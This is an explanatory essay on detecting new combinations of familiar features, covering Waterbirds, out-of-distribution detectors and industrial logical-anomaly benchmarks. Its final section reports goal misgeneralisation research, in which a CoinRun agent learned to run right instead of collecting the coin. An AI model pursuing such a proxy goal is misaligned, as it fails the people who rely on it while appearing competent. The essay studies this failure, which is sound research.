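Average accuracy rose on all five data sets as the models abstained more, but accuracy on the worst group did not reliably improve. On CelebA, where the models had to recognise hair colour in pictures of celebrities' faces, it fell with more abstention. On Waterbirds it rose slightly and then fell. Jones and colleagues compared each model with an imaginary one that gives the same number of right and wrong answers but spreads them over the images regardless of group. The real models did worse on the worst group than the imaginary ones, so abstaining helped the other groups more.

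Abstaining can lower a group's accuracy because it removes the least confident answers, whether they are right or wrong. Suppose two groups each have signed confidence (positive for right answers, negative for wrong ones) that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model gets 95% of one group right and 40% of the other. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 1, accuracy rises to 99.5% in the first group and falls to 32% in the second. Most of the second group's curve is below zero, so most of its confident answers are wrong.

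Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric curves, abstention helps if accuracy starts above 50% and hurts if it starts below. The worst group in Waterbirds starts above 50%, but the theorem does not cover it because its curve is lopsided, with a long tail of confident errors.

Confidence is therefore a poor warning for a waterbird on land. As with the duck in the meadow, a model that relies on the background can give "landbird" high confidence, so its confidence does not measure ambiguity. Jones and colleagues got similar results with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and averages the resulting predictions. These variants all come from one trained network, so they may well share its reliance on the background.

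Group DRO largely solved the problem. Its models already had similar accuracy on all groups, and abstention then improved accuracy on every group, though a small gap remained on Waterbirds. Abstention therefore works best for models that already handle the rare pairing.

Uncertainty about the label can also be high for images that aren't new. Li and colleagues found that classifiers trained on ImageNet were much less certain about ordinary ImageNet images that show several objects, because more than one label is correct. Confidence barely separated these images from images of new categories, with an AUROC of about 0.6. They also found that methods that average over many possible settings of a network's weights became worse at detecting new categories as the training set grew. In Waterbirds, more data with the same proportions would eliminate the wrong rules and so reduce the ambiguity, but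 waterbirds on land would still make up 1.2% of the images.

### Distance in feature space

Other detectors ignore the label scores and check whether an image's features are far from those of the training images. The best-known one uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in units of the usual spread. For each class c, one calculates the average feature vector μ_c of its training images, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how much the features vary within classes. The novelty score of an image x with features e(x) is

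d²(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a difference count for less in directions where training images vary a lot. As Li and colleagues point out, this amounts to modelling each class as a bell-shaped cloud, so the score is a density estimate in feature space. Stretching a feature by a constant factor doesn't change the score, because the spread changes by the same factor, but discarding a feature can change it greatly.

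Suppose a network computes one number for the bird and one for the background. Each is about +1 for the water version and −1 for the land version, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 5% of the images in each class show the bird on the wrong background. The waterbird class then averages 1 for the bird and 0.9 for the background. The variance within a class is 0.04 for the bird and 0.23 for the background, which varies more because of the mismatched images. A waterbird on land, with features 1 and −1, has a squared distance of 1.9²/0.23 = 15.7 from the waterbird average. For a typical waterbird on water, the squared distance is about 1.

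| Features the network keeps | Squared distance of a waterbird on land | Nearest class |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and background | 15.7 | Waterbird |
| Bird only | 0 | Waterbird |
| Background only | 0.04 | Landbird |

If the correlation had been complete, the distance in the first row would have been 100 from both classes. A few exceptions to the correlation lower the novelty score a lot, but the pair is still detectable.

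Nearest-neighbour detectors score an image by its distance to the k-th closest training image, for a chosen k, without assuming that the training images form clouds. With the features above and the real group sizes, a new waterbird on land has 56 training images from its own group nearby. At k = 10 its distance is about 0.1, and it looks ordinary. At k = 100, at least 44 of the neighbours must come from other groups, and the distance jumps to about 1.5. So the choice of k determines whether 56 examples are enough to make a pair familiar.

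None of the papers described here reports how any detector scores waterbirds on land, or their density in several representations. The comparison would be easy to run, because the test set has equal numbers of waterbirds on land and on water. One could score both groups in pixels, in a trained classifier's features and in a general-purpose model's features. The house-number results give little reason to expect much from pixels. The outcome in learned features is an open question, because real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, and the two that matter here may account for little of the total distance.

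### Backgrounds without a bird

In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) instead tested detectors on the backgrounds alone. They trained classifiers on versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 70% or 90% of the birds had the matching background, then tested them on scenes of land and water with no bird, and on unrelated images such as house numbers and indoor scenes. Their detector used the energy score, which combines a classifier's scores for all labels into one number. The table gives FPR95, the share of abnormal images that the detector accepted as normal.

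| Training birds on the matching background | Bare backgrounds | Unrelated images (average of three collections) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.89% | 19.20% |
| 70% | 74.22% | 37.35% |
| 90% | 74.39% | 51.32% |

Ming and colleagues conclude that the correlation makes detection much worse, but for bare backgrounds the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The results varied between training runs by a standard deviation of 12 to 13 points, about as much as the whole rise from 50% to 90%. Even with no correlation, the detector accepted 60% of the bare backgrounds, so some of the difficulty must come from every training image containing one of these backgrounds. The classifiers did use the background as a cue, though, since on average they labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the empty land scenes as landbirds.

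An empty forest is a familiar feature without its partner, which is a different case from a new pairing.

| | Waterbird on land | Land with no bird |
|---|---|---|
| Joint frequency | 1.2% | 0 |
| Separate frequencies, multiplied | 17.2% | 0 |
| Background alone | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| Right response | "waterbird" | reject |

The value "no bird" never occurred in training, so the empty forest has a probability of zero even when that probability is computed from the separate frequencies of its features. It looks normal only if the description omits whether a bird is present. In the terms of the language tests, the empty forest contains a new atom, while the waterbird on land is a rare compound of familiar atoms. A detector might flag every empty forest and still accept every waterbird on land, or the reverse.

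Ming and colleagues also compared five detectors at a correlation of 70%. The Mahalanobis detector wrongly accepted only 0.80% of the unrelated images, compared with 37.35% for the energy score. On bare backgrounds, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 69.35%, hardly better than the energy score's 74.22%.

The same formula gave very different results with other features. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) applied it to CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned web images. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (Regmi, 2026 conference paper) applied it to a smaller network trained further on Waterbirds.

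| Features used by the Mahalanobis detector | Bare backgrounds accepted (FPR95) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds, in the 2021 paper | 69.35% |
| ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds, in Regmi's paper | 93.60% |
| CLIP, with no training on Waterbirds | 2.21% |

The experiments used different training procedures, so the first two figures aren't strictly comparable with each other, but both are too far from CLIP's for that to matter much. CLIP was trained on pictures of all kinds of things, which presumably rewarded separating a forest from a forest with a bird in it. Training a network to tell two kinds of bird apart doesn't reward that distinction, because every image contains a bird.

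CLIP's features are not better for every purpose. When the normal images came from ten ImageNet categories and the abnormal ones from twenty similar categories, the Mahalanobis detector on CLIP features accepted 78.32% of the abnormal images. Training can also reduce the advantage. A confidence score from a classifier fitted to Waterbirds on top of CLIP accepted 39.57% of the bare backgrounds, while a score that only compared each image with the class names accepted 5.87%.

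Regmi's own method trains the classifier on artificial outliers. For each training image, it finds the pixels that most affect the score for the correct label, which are mostly on the bird, and alters them until the bird is unrecognisable. The classifier then learns to favour no label on these images while still classifying the intact ones. The method accepted 11.37% of bare backgrounds, compared with 60.41% for ordinary confidence and 31.71% for the best of the 30 competing methods. Average accuracy barely changed (93.59% against 93.72%). But the outliers train the network to detect that the bird is missing, so there is no reason to think it would also flag an intact gull in a forest.

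### Finding the right directions

Li and colleagues argue that these detectors fail for a more general reason. The detectors measure distance in a classifier's features or uncertainty about its labels, and neither is a measure of whether an image is abnormal. They also tested how well any detector could do with the features of networks trained on ImageNet. As an "oracle", they trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal and abnormal images, although a real detector has no access to the abnormal ones. Even the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet from a collection of similar images of other categories. With features from the largest network they tested, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error (1 minus its AUROC) was still more than 5%. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a non-linear classifier might do better with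 the same features.

The Mahalanobis detector did much worse than the oracle. To find out why, Li and colleagues kept only the 32 to 256 directions in feature space that worked best for a given set of abnormal images. The detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average, so the other directions had mostly been adding noise. But the 32 directions that worked best for detecting the similar categories made the detector worse at spotting images of textures and images of plants and animals. So someone who doesn't know in advance what the abnormal inputs will look like cannot choose the directions.

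A closer fit to the normal data doesn't help either. When Li and colleagues replaced the measured covariances with cruder ones, the model fit the ImageNet features less accurately but detected abnormal images better.

In the two-feature example, the direction "bird minus background" separates waterbirds on land from the three other groups. Landbirds on water lie at the opposite end of that direction, with the matched pairs in between. No single cut along any direction can separate both kinds of mismatch from both kinds of match, because whether a pair matches depends on the relation between the two features. A linear oracle would fail at this task even though the features contain all the information needed.

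However, Waterbirds may be a fairly easy case. Bird and background both predict the label, so training rewards the network for representing both. A new pairing that involves a feature with no bearing on the label, such as the time of day, could be much harder to detect. Li and colleagues' network barely detected dogs (AUROC 0.537) because its training never required it to distinguish them from cats.

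Li and colleagues distinguish shifts that introduce new categories from shifts that leave the label unchanged. A waterbird on land is the second kind, because only the background is unusual. For such shifts, they argue, it is often better for a model to classify the image correctly than to flag it as novel. These two aims can conflict. When the researchers trained a classifier to give uncertain predictions on a large set of outliers, its accuracy on altered images of familiar categories fell by more than 10 points.

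### Telling a model to ignore the background

A vision-language model takes both images and text, so a user can tell it which feature to use. Roder and Schweighofer asked Qwen3-VL, an open model from 2025, whether each Waterbirds picture showed a landbird or a waterbird species, and told it to ignore the background. They also tested CLIP, which picked the class name that best matched the image, and SAM 3, which outlines whatever object the user names. None of the three models was trained on Waterbirds.

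| Model | Worst group | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier trained on Waterbirds | 74.9% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3-VL, told to ignore the background | 70.6% | 86.5% |
| SAM 3 | 38.0% | 64.1% |
| CLIP | 31.5% | 60.0% |

Without the instruction to classify by the bird, Qwen3-VL's accuracy dropped significantly. Even with it, the model did slightly worse on its worst group than an ordinary classifier trained on the skewed data. The instruction should remove the ambiguity, because it explicitly rules out classifying by background, so the remaining errors must have other causes, probably including mislabelled species in the benchmark. These are not the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

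On another benchmark, with four dog breeds in six settings, CLIP outperformed specially trained classifiers in most of the tests. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that this is because dogs are common in its pretraining images and breeds are not strongly tied to places. Waterbirds are strongly tied to water, both in the world and in the Waterbirds benchmark.

Roder and Schweighofer's own method creates the missing pairs of bird and background. One person spent a little over four hours marking which patches of 287 training images contained the bird. A small network trained on these marks separated birds from backgrounds in the remaining training images, and a program then pasted the birds onto other backgrounds at random. This comes close to sampling from the distribution that Puli and colleagues define, in which bird and background are independent. With all the mismatched images removed from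 training, the method reached 92.2% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 79.1% for the next-best method. Methods that train classifiers to disagree are also meant to work without mismatched training images, but they don't need anyone to mark the birds.

CLIP is the clearest example of the two questions having different answers. A distance computed on its features detected nearly all the empty backgrounds, but a larger version of CLIP, used as a classifier, mislabelled more than two thirds of the images in its worst group.

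## Normal parts in a wrong combination: factory inspection

On a production line, a new combination of good parts is a fault, and someone has to take the product off the line. In other tasks, a model should handle new combinations as it does familiar ones. A classifier should still call a gull a waterbird when it appears in a forest, and a model that names pairs of attributes and objects should accept "old dog" even if no old dog appeared in training.

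The best-known test case is a bag of hardware from MVTec LOCO AD, a collection of 3,644 images of five products published by the machine-vision software company MVTec. *Set Features for Anomaly Detection* (Cohen, Tzachor and Hoshen, 2023) describes the normal bag as holding two screws of different lengths, two nuts and two washers. One kind of faulty bag has a third nut in place of one washer. Every part in it is undamaged and could have come from a normal bag.

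### Structural and logical anomalies

MVTec LOCO AD contains two kinds of fault. Structural anomalies are local damage, such as scratches, dents or contamination. Logical anomalies break a rule about the product as a whole, for example when a required object is missing or a permitted object is in the wrong place. *Normality Prior Guided Multi-Semantic Fusion Network for Unsupervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives examples from the breakfast box, where a damaged tangerine is a structural anomaly and missing almonds are a logical one.

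For each product, a detector trains only on images of normal items, about 350 of them, because faults are rare and nobody can list them all in advance. The test set has roughly 100 normal images, 100 structural anomalies and 100 logical anomalies.

Whether the faulty bag counts as a new combination of familiar features depends on which features we use. If the features are small patches of the image, all of them are familiar and only their combination is new. If the features are the number of nuts and the number of washers, the bag is new because of a single feature, since "three nuts" is a value that never occurred before.

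The juice bottle is a closer match for the duck in the meadow. In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (Efe and Temizel, 2026), the normal bottles hold cherry, orange or banana juice, each with the matching fruit on its label. A bottle of cherry juice with a banana on the label has a familiar juice and a familiar label in an unfamiliar combination.

| Description | Three nuts and one washer | Cherry juice, banana label |
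|---|---|---|
| Patches, one at a time | Familiar | Familiar |
| Counts or attributes, one at a time | New | Familiar |
| Counts or attributes, jointly | New | New |

### PatchCore: the most distant patch

*Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduces PatchCore, a detector based on the idea that a single abnormal patch is enough to make an image abnormal. The detector works in four steps.

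1. A network pretrained on ImageNet photographs turns each normal image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each patch. PatchCore takes them from the middle layers, because the last layers have lost local detail and are specialised for classifying photographs.
2. It averages each vector with those of the neighbouring patches.
3. It stores the results from all normal images in a memory bank. To keep the bank small, it repeatedly selects the patch that lies furthest from those already selected, and discards the rest.
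4. For a test image, it finds the nearest stored patch to each patch and takes the largest of these distances.

In symbols, the basic score is

s = max over m of ( min over n of ‖m − n‖ ),

where m runs over the patches of the test image and n over the stored patches. PatchCore then raises the score if the nearest stored patch was itself unusual among normal patches.

On MVTec AD, an older benchmark that consists mostly of local damage, PatchCore reached an AUROC of 99.6%. But its scoring formula has no term for how many patches of each kind an image has, so a bag with three nuts gets a low anomaly score as long as each nut resembles some nut in the memory bank.

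### SINBAD: the whole set of patches

Cohen and colleagues' detector, SINBAD, also measures distance from normal examples in the features of an ImageNet network, but it treats an image as an unordered set of patches and applies the distance to a description of the whole set.

1. It computes a feature vector for each patch.
2. It multiplies each vector by a matrix of random numbers. Each row of the matrix defines a direction in feature space, and the product gives the patch's position along it.
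3. For each direction, it makes a histogram of the positions of all the patches in the image.
4. It joins the histograms into one long vector, which describes the whole image.
5. It measures how far this vector lies from the vectors of normal images.

For the last step it uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is expressed in units of the usual spread. One of the Waterbirds detectors applied the same measure to a classifier's features. In practice, Cohen and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest normal images instead of to their average, because this worked slightly better.

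A toy example shows how the two detectors differ. Suppose two numbers describe each patch. A nut patch is (1, 0), a washer patch is (0, 1), and everything else in the bag is (0, 0). A chip in a washer gives a patch of (0, 4).

Take the direction that subtracts the second number from the first. Nut patches land at 1, washer patches at −1 and the rest at 0. If the histogram has one bin below −0.5, one above 0.5 and one in between, the outer bins count washer patches and nut patches. In normal bags, let each outer bin hold 20 patches on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and let the two counts vary independently. (We can ignore the middle bin, because the other two determine it.)

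A bag with three nuts and one washer has counts of about 30 and 10. Each count is 5 standard deviations from its average, so the squared distance is 25 + 25 = 50, compared with about 2 for a typical normal bag. The chip has a value of −4, which is in the same bin as the washer patches, so it doesn't change the histogram.

| Bag | Distance of the furthest patch | Squared distance of the histogram |
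|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | about 2 |
| Three nuts, one washer | 0 | about 50 |
| Chipped washer | 3 | about 2 |

Another direction could have hidden the fault. If we add the two numbers, nuts and washers both get 1, so the two bags have identical histograms. We don't know beforehand which directions will separate normal from faulty images, so SINBAD uses many random ones.

Different sets of patch features can have the same average, so averaging them, though simpler, can fail to tell the sets apart. If a feature measures size, a bag with one part of size 1 and one of size 3 has the same average as a bag with two parts of size 2. In a version of SINBAD without its raw-pixel component, replacing the histograms with averages lowered the AUROC for logical anomalies in the screw bag from 77.5 to 65.0. Histograms along the network's original features instead of random directions scored 68.2.

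Cohen and colleagues compared SINBAD with several detectors. One of them, GCAD, reconstructs local and global features of an image and checks for discrepancies. It comes from the group that created the MVTec LOCO dataset. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| | PatchCore | GCAD | SINBAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical anomalies, screw bag | 55.3 | 56.0 | 81.1 |
| Logical anomalies, pushpins | 62.2 | 97.5 | 88.9 |
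| Logical anomalies, average of five products | 69.0 | 86.0 | 91.2 |
| Structural anomalies, average of five products | 78.9 | 80.7 | 85.5 |

The printed average for PatchCore is 69.0, but its scores for the five products average 68.4. On the screw bag, PatchCore is barely better than chance at finding logical anomalies, although it scores 86.6 on structural anomalies in the same bags.

SINBAD's lead on structural anomalies is surprising, because the toy histogram could not detect the chip. Cohen and colleagues suggest that normal images of some products vary so much that patch detectors raise false alarms. EfficientAD, which trains one network to imitate another on normal images, does better than SINBAD on structural anomalies, scoring 94.7, and scores 86.8 on logical ones. Averaging the two detectors' anomaly scores gave 95.8 and 92.7, better than either alone. Detectors that combine patches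 with whole-image statistics have since become common. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSLAD*, report 93.1 on MVTec LOCO with a single detector that does both.

### When position matters

An unordered set of features does not include their positions. In the pushpin tray, each of the 15 compartments should hold exactly one pin. If someone moves a pin into its neighbour's compartment, one compartment is empty and another holds two, but the tray still has 15 pins and the whole-image histogram hardly changes.

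Cohen and colleagues give this as the likely reason GCAD beat SINBAD on pushpins. SINBAD recovers some information about position by also computing histograms for smaller crops of the image. This raised its score on the screw bag from 76.2 to 81.1 but didn't help with the pushpins (89.9 without the smaller crops, 88.9 with them).

Ignoring position helps with the screw bag, where the parts can lie anywhere. Nearly every bag has a new arrangement of parts, so a detector that used exact positions could find a new combination in each one.

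### New scenes and three memories

MVTec LOCO was for some years the only benchmark for logical anomalies, and its photographs were taken under controlled conditions. *VID-AD* (Nakata, Zou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger one with 10 scenes, each photographed in five ways: on a white background, on a background of cables, on a mesh, in low light and out of focus. This makes 50 tasks and 10,395 images. Each task has 50 normal training images, and all the faults are logical. The "Tools" scene resembles the screw bag, except that its two bolts, two washers and two nuts also have to lie in the left, middle and right bins.

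PatchCore averaged 44.5% in the original tests, slightly worse than chance, and 50.3% when Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reran it in *EviRef*. Such reruns can differ a great deal from the original tests. For example, CSAD, a detector that learns to divide an image into components, rose from 66.2% to 81.9%. But PatchCore was close to chance both times, while SINBAD scored 81.8% in the rerun.

Nakata and colleagues' own detector changes the representation to text. A vision-language model describes each image, prompted to cover features such as the number, colour and position of the objects. The method trains a text encoder to tell descriptions of normal images from contradictory versions, then measures the distance from each new description to the nearest normal ones. It averaged 83.1%. For one scene, the descriptions sometimes left out the relative length of the sticks, which is part of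 the rule there, so the detector could not measure differences in length in those cases.

EviRef, a detector by Huang and colleagues, has the best result on VID-AD, 92.1%. Other networks first find, in normal images, the parts named in the scene's rules, and EviRef stores the average features of each kind of part. It then turns a new image into a map of parts by labeling every location with the kind of part it most resembles. Finally, it compares the image with three separate memories of normal images.

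- The occupancy memory records what share of the image, and of each of its quarters, each kind of part covers. The score is a Mahalanobis distance, so this memory resembles the toy histogram with named parts in place of bins.
- The relation memory records the distance and direction between each pair of kinds of part, and the ratio of their areas. The score is the Mahalanobis distance of the most unusual pair.
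- The semantic memory stores a single CLIP feature vector for each whole image. The score is the average distance to the five nearest normal vectors.

EviRef puts the three scores on a common scale and adds them. Occupancy alone reached 81.8%, relation 81.2% and the semantic memory 71.5%, and together they reached 88.9%. The remaining gain came from one scene, where EviRef also reads a label because the colour of a rope has to match a word on it.

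The semantic memory is the weakest of the three, but it helps with a case the other two handle poorly. Huang and colleagues point out that a list of known parts has no entry for a new kind of part. The detector may label the new part as the known part it most resembles, and the map of parts then looks normal. In one faulty image, tomatoes and a potato replaced some of the usual fruit, and EviRef labelled them as kiwis and oranges. The semantic score rose several times as much as the occupancy and relation scores, which rose only moderately. Adding the semantic memory to the relation memory raised the average from 81.2% to 88.2%.

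In the language tests, treating "Who directed" as a single unit turned "Who produced" from a new compound into a new atom. A list of parts can cause the reverse mistake by labeling a new atom as a familiar one. So a representation designed to reveal new combinations can miss new parts, which a patch detector might catch easily.

EviRef also flags harmless changes in arrangement. It scored one normal image of cookies, with the tray turned by about 45 degrees, as more abnormal than 86% of the faulty images in that task. Its relation memory uses fixed image coordinates, so turning the tray changes all the directions between parts. The rule for that scene is about which cookies lie on which dish, so turning the tray does not break it.

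### Objects with a part in the wrong place

The same idea can extend from factory scenes to everyday objects. In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) propose CoOD, a detector that needs no training. A language model lists the visible parts of each category, such as the body and handle of a cup, and CLIP locates them in the image. CoOD then computes two scores.

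The Component Shift Score measures how well each part matches its name. For each part, CoOD blurs the rest of the image and compares the result with the text. It averages these comparisons over the parts, multiplies the average by the probability that CLIP gives the category, and keeps the highest product over all categories.

The Compositional Consistency Score measures how well the layout matches that of a training image. CoOD pairs patches of the test image with similar patches of the training image, then looks for one transformation (a combination of shifting, rotating, scaling and slanting) that carries the positions of the first set onto those of the second. The score is the average over the pairs of

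e^(−d²) × similarity,

where d is the distance that remains between the two patches after the transformation. If a cup has its handle on the inside, the handle may still match the word "handle" perfectly, but no such transformation will line up all the parts with those of a normal cup, so the score falls.

Liu and colleagues built two test sets for combinations of parts. For the first, they grouped ImageNet categories that share parts, such as unicycle, tricycle and mountain bike, and treated each category in turn as normal and the others in its group as abnormal. For the second, they used an image generator to draw objects with a part in an impossible position, along with matching normal versions. The table compares CoOD with a simplified version and a standard detector. The simplified version has the part names but doesn't isolate the parts or check their layout. The standard detector compares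 the image only with the category names.

| | Shared parts: AUROC | Shared parts: FPR95 | Impossible positions: AUROC | Impossible positions: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOD | 75.4 | 66.7 | 94.2 | 46.4 |
| Part names only | 64.6 | 83.4 | 81.1 | 58.0 |
| Category names only | 68.8 | 78.0 | 54.5 | 95.5 |

These are large gains over the other detectors, but CoOD still accepts nearly half of the impossible objects when it accepts 95% of the normal ones. For the categories with shared parts, it accepts two thirds of them. Liu and colleagues note that this set does not isolate composition well, because the categories also differ in other ways. The generated set isolates it better, but all its faults are of a kind that a layout score should detect.

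### Scoring a pair against its separate frequencies

All these detectors get their features from neural networks. When the data already come as a list of items, a much simpler score can find unusual pairs. *Beauty and Brains* (Bertens, Vreeken and Siebes, 2015) introduced one for records such as shopping baskets.

In their example, about half the people in a data set drink Coke and the other half drink Pepsi, but almost nobody drinks both. A person who drinks both has two common habits. Bertens and colleagues argue that existing methods, which score a whole record by how well the common patterns in the data describe it, would see nothing odd here. Their own score compares a pair with what its separate frequencies predict:

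score = log₂ [ P(X) · P(Y) / P(X and Y) ].

Here P(X) is the share of records that contain X, and a record gets the score of its most surprising pair. A pair's score is the ratio of joint to separate frequencies from the Waterbirds table, inverted and put on a logarithmic scale. For a waterbird on land, the ratio of 0.068 becomes a score of 3.9 bits.

When a pair occurs exactly once in N records, P(X and Y) is 1/N, so the score is the logarithm of N · P(X) · P(Y), the number of times the pair would be expected to occur if the items were independent. If half of 1,000 people drink Coke and half drink Pepsi, we would expect about 250 to drink both. If only one does, the score is log₂ 250, or 8.0 bits. If X and Y each occur in only 1% of the records, the expected number is 0.1 and the score is −3.3 bits, so seeing the pair once is not surprising. A plain joint table would give both pairs the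 same probability of 0.001.

Most pairs of rare features never occur together in a data set of ordinary size, so their absence is of little use to a detector of new combinations. The absence of a pair of common features is more informative, because it suggests that something prevents them from occurring together.

The score works for the juice bottle. Among 360 bottles with equal numbers of the three juices, a single bottle of cherry juice with a banana label scores about log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits. The score fails for the screw bag if the items are counts. "Three nuts" and "one washer" each occur only once, in the same bag, so either count alone would reveal the fault, but the pair scores −8.5 bits. The bag's other pairs score about 0, as they do in a normal bag.

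Checking all possible patterns against each other takes too long for most data sets, so Bertens and colleagues first choose a small set of patterns that compresses the data well. They recommend using their score alongside others, particularly one that detects records that are improbable as a whole.

### Who chose the features?

These representations may succeed because their designers knew which combinations matter. SINBAD describes an image by its mixture of patches, and the faults in MVTec LOCO often change that mixture. EviRef has separate memories for the amount, kind and arrangement of parts, and VID-AD defines its faults by similar properties: quantity, length, type, placement and relation. EviRef also gets the names of the parts from the scene's rules. Efe and Temizel list several detectors that receive even more help, in which a language model turns people's descriptions of the rules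 into checklists, logical formulas or program code.

The results on the two benchmarks support the objection. LogSAD, a detector with matching rules written for MVTec LOCO, scored 89.3% there. Huang and colleagues left out those rules when they ran it on VID-AD, because the rules didn't apply to the new scenes. The table gives AUROC for logical anomalies.

| Detector | MVTec LOCO | VID-AD |
|---|---|---|
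| PatchCore | 68.4 | 50.3 |
| LogSAD | 89.3 | 68.6 |
| SINBAD | 91.2 | 81.8 |
| EviRef | 90.2 | 92.1 |

SINBAD was first tested on MVTec LOCO and does slightly better there than EviRef, but EviRef does much better on VID-AD, which it was designed for. VID-AD also has far fewer training images per task, so the change of rules doesn't account for all of the drop in SINBAD's and LogSAD's performance.

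But the objection doesn't explain everything. SINBAD still beats PatchCore by more than 30 points on scenes created after Cohen and colleagues designed the method. They also applied it to recordings from motion sensors, pens and speech, treating each recording as a set of time windows, and it averaged 96.8% against 94.4% for the best competing method. *SALAD* (2025) reports 96.1% on MVTec LOCO with a method that learns, without hand-made labels, how a product's parts are laid out. *ObjectCore* (2026) learns a product's composition from a few images, with no other information about the product, by matching each object in a test image to one in a normal image. When Liu and colleagues replaced the language model's list of parts in CoOD with groups of similar image regions, AUROC fell by only 0.5 points on one ImageNet test but by 2.4 on a test with bird species.

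So a designer doesn't have to know that the bag should contain two nuts, but still has to decide that the number and kind of objects matter and that other regularities in the training images do not. The second decision is harder than it looks. Efe and Temizel darkened or zoomed out some of the MVTec LOCO test images and left the rest unchanged. These changes don't affect whether a product is correct, but the AUROC of CSAD fell from 97.7% to 68.1%, and that of SALAD from 96.4% to 62.3%. Efe and Temizel suggest that a darker image or a smaller object can look abnormal because all the normal images have the same lighting and camera position.

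The training data has the same complete correlation as the bird example, because every normal bag contains two nuts and is brightly lit. The rules "normal bags have two nuts" and "normal bags are brightly lit" both fit this data perfectly, but they give different results for a correct bag in dim light. A low density does not show which rule a bag broke, or whether that rule matters to anyone.

*Component-aware anomaly detection framework for adjustable and logical industrial visual inspection* (2023) distinguishes an anomaly, which it calls an "objective concept from the perspective of data distribution", from a defect, which depends on what people want from the product. This seems right about defects, but anomalies aren't fully objective either. PatchCore and SINBAD learned from the same photographs, yet PatchCore scores the bag with three nuts as ordinary and SINBAD scores it as highly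 unusual.

A manufacturer can easily supply the outside knowledge needed, because it wrote the rules. In Efe and Temizel's method, a person describes the correct product, a language model proposes ways to violate the description, and an image editor applies them to normal photographs. After people check the results, a classifier learns to separate the edited images from the originals. This is close to estimating a density ratio whose reference distribution consists of the faults someone expects.

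Their classifier scored 94.9% on the unchanged test images, slightly below CSAD and SALAD, but 94.1% on the mixture with darkened and zoomed-out images. When trained without darkening or zooming, it still scored 92.5% on the mixture. It learned about faults from the description and the 20 types of violation that the language model proposed for each product. It may still reject a combination that is wrong in a way none of them covers, but its training doesn't guarantee that.

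## A coin moved from its usual place: an agent trained under two indistinguishable goals

The classifiers and inspection systems described so far judge one image at a time, while an agent repeatedly chooses an action and observes the result. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, the agent receives a numerical reward instead of labels for the right actions, and training makes the choices that led to reward more likely. If two features always occur together when the reward arrives, the reward doesn't indicate which one it was for, just as the labels didn't indicate whether they referred to the bird or the background.

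The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with new levels. A program generates the levels, and in each one the character starts at the far left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin gives the only reward.

### Where the agent went

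In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural-network agent on 100,000 levels, always with the coin next to the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested it on levels with the coin at a random place within reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but its behaviour fits a different reward from the one it received in training.

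A character that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so a count of coins needs a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that switched at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues instead calculated the rate at which a policy that cannot see the coin would miss it. Their agent missed the coin less often than that, so the coin may have had a little influence.

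Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent do much better on the test, and doing so in more levels helped further.

The network has two outputs: an actor, which chooses the next action, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow and guides the actor's training. The researchers also gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Then they made the end wall permeable. An actor that aimed for the critic's highest estimates would have stayed at the wall, but this one kept moving right and passed through it all 114 times it got there. So the actor's behaviour fits "move right" and the critic's estimates fit "be at the wall", rather than "get the coin".

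To separate a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. In one, the path comes from aiming at some reward R. In the other, it comes from a fixed table d of responses to whatever the agent observes:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

Here η is the prior weight of each reward or table. Goal misgeneralisation means that the test reward is low and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average. The definition was checked in a small grid world, using paths that lead to where the goal used to be. The negative log probability of these paths was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so the agent explanation fits them far better. For a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere, the figures were 72 and 69, so the device explanation fits slightly better.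 The calculation takes too much computation for a game like CoinRun, where the evidence is the behaviour itself.

### Later agents

The CoinRun result is five years old and came from a small network, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the moved coin as its example of goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the result and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level later found coins anywhere.

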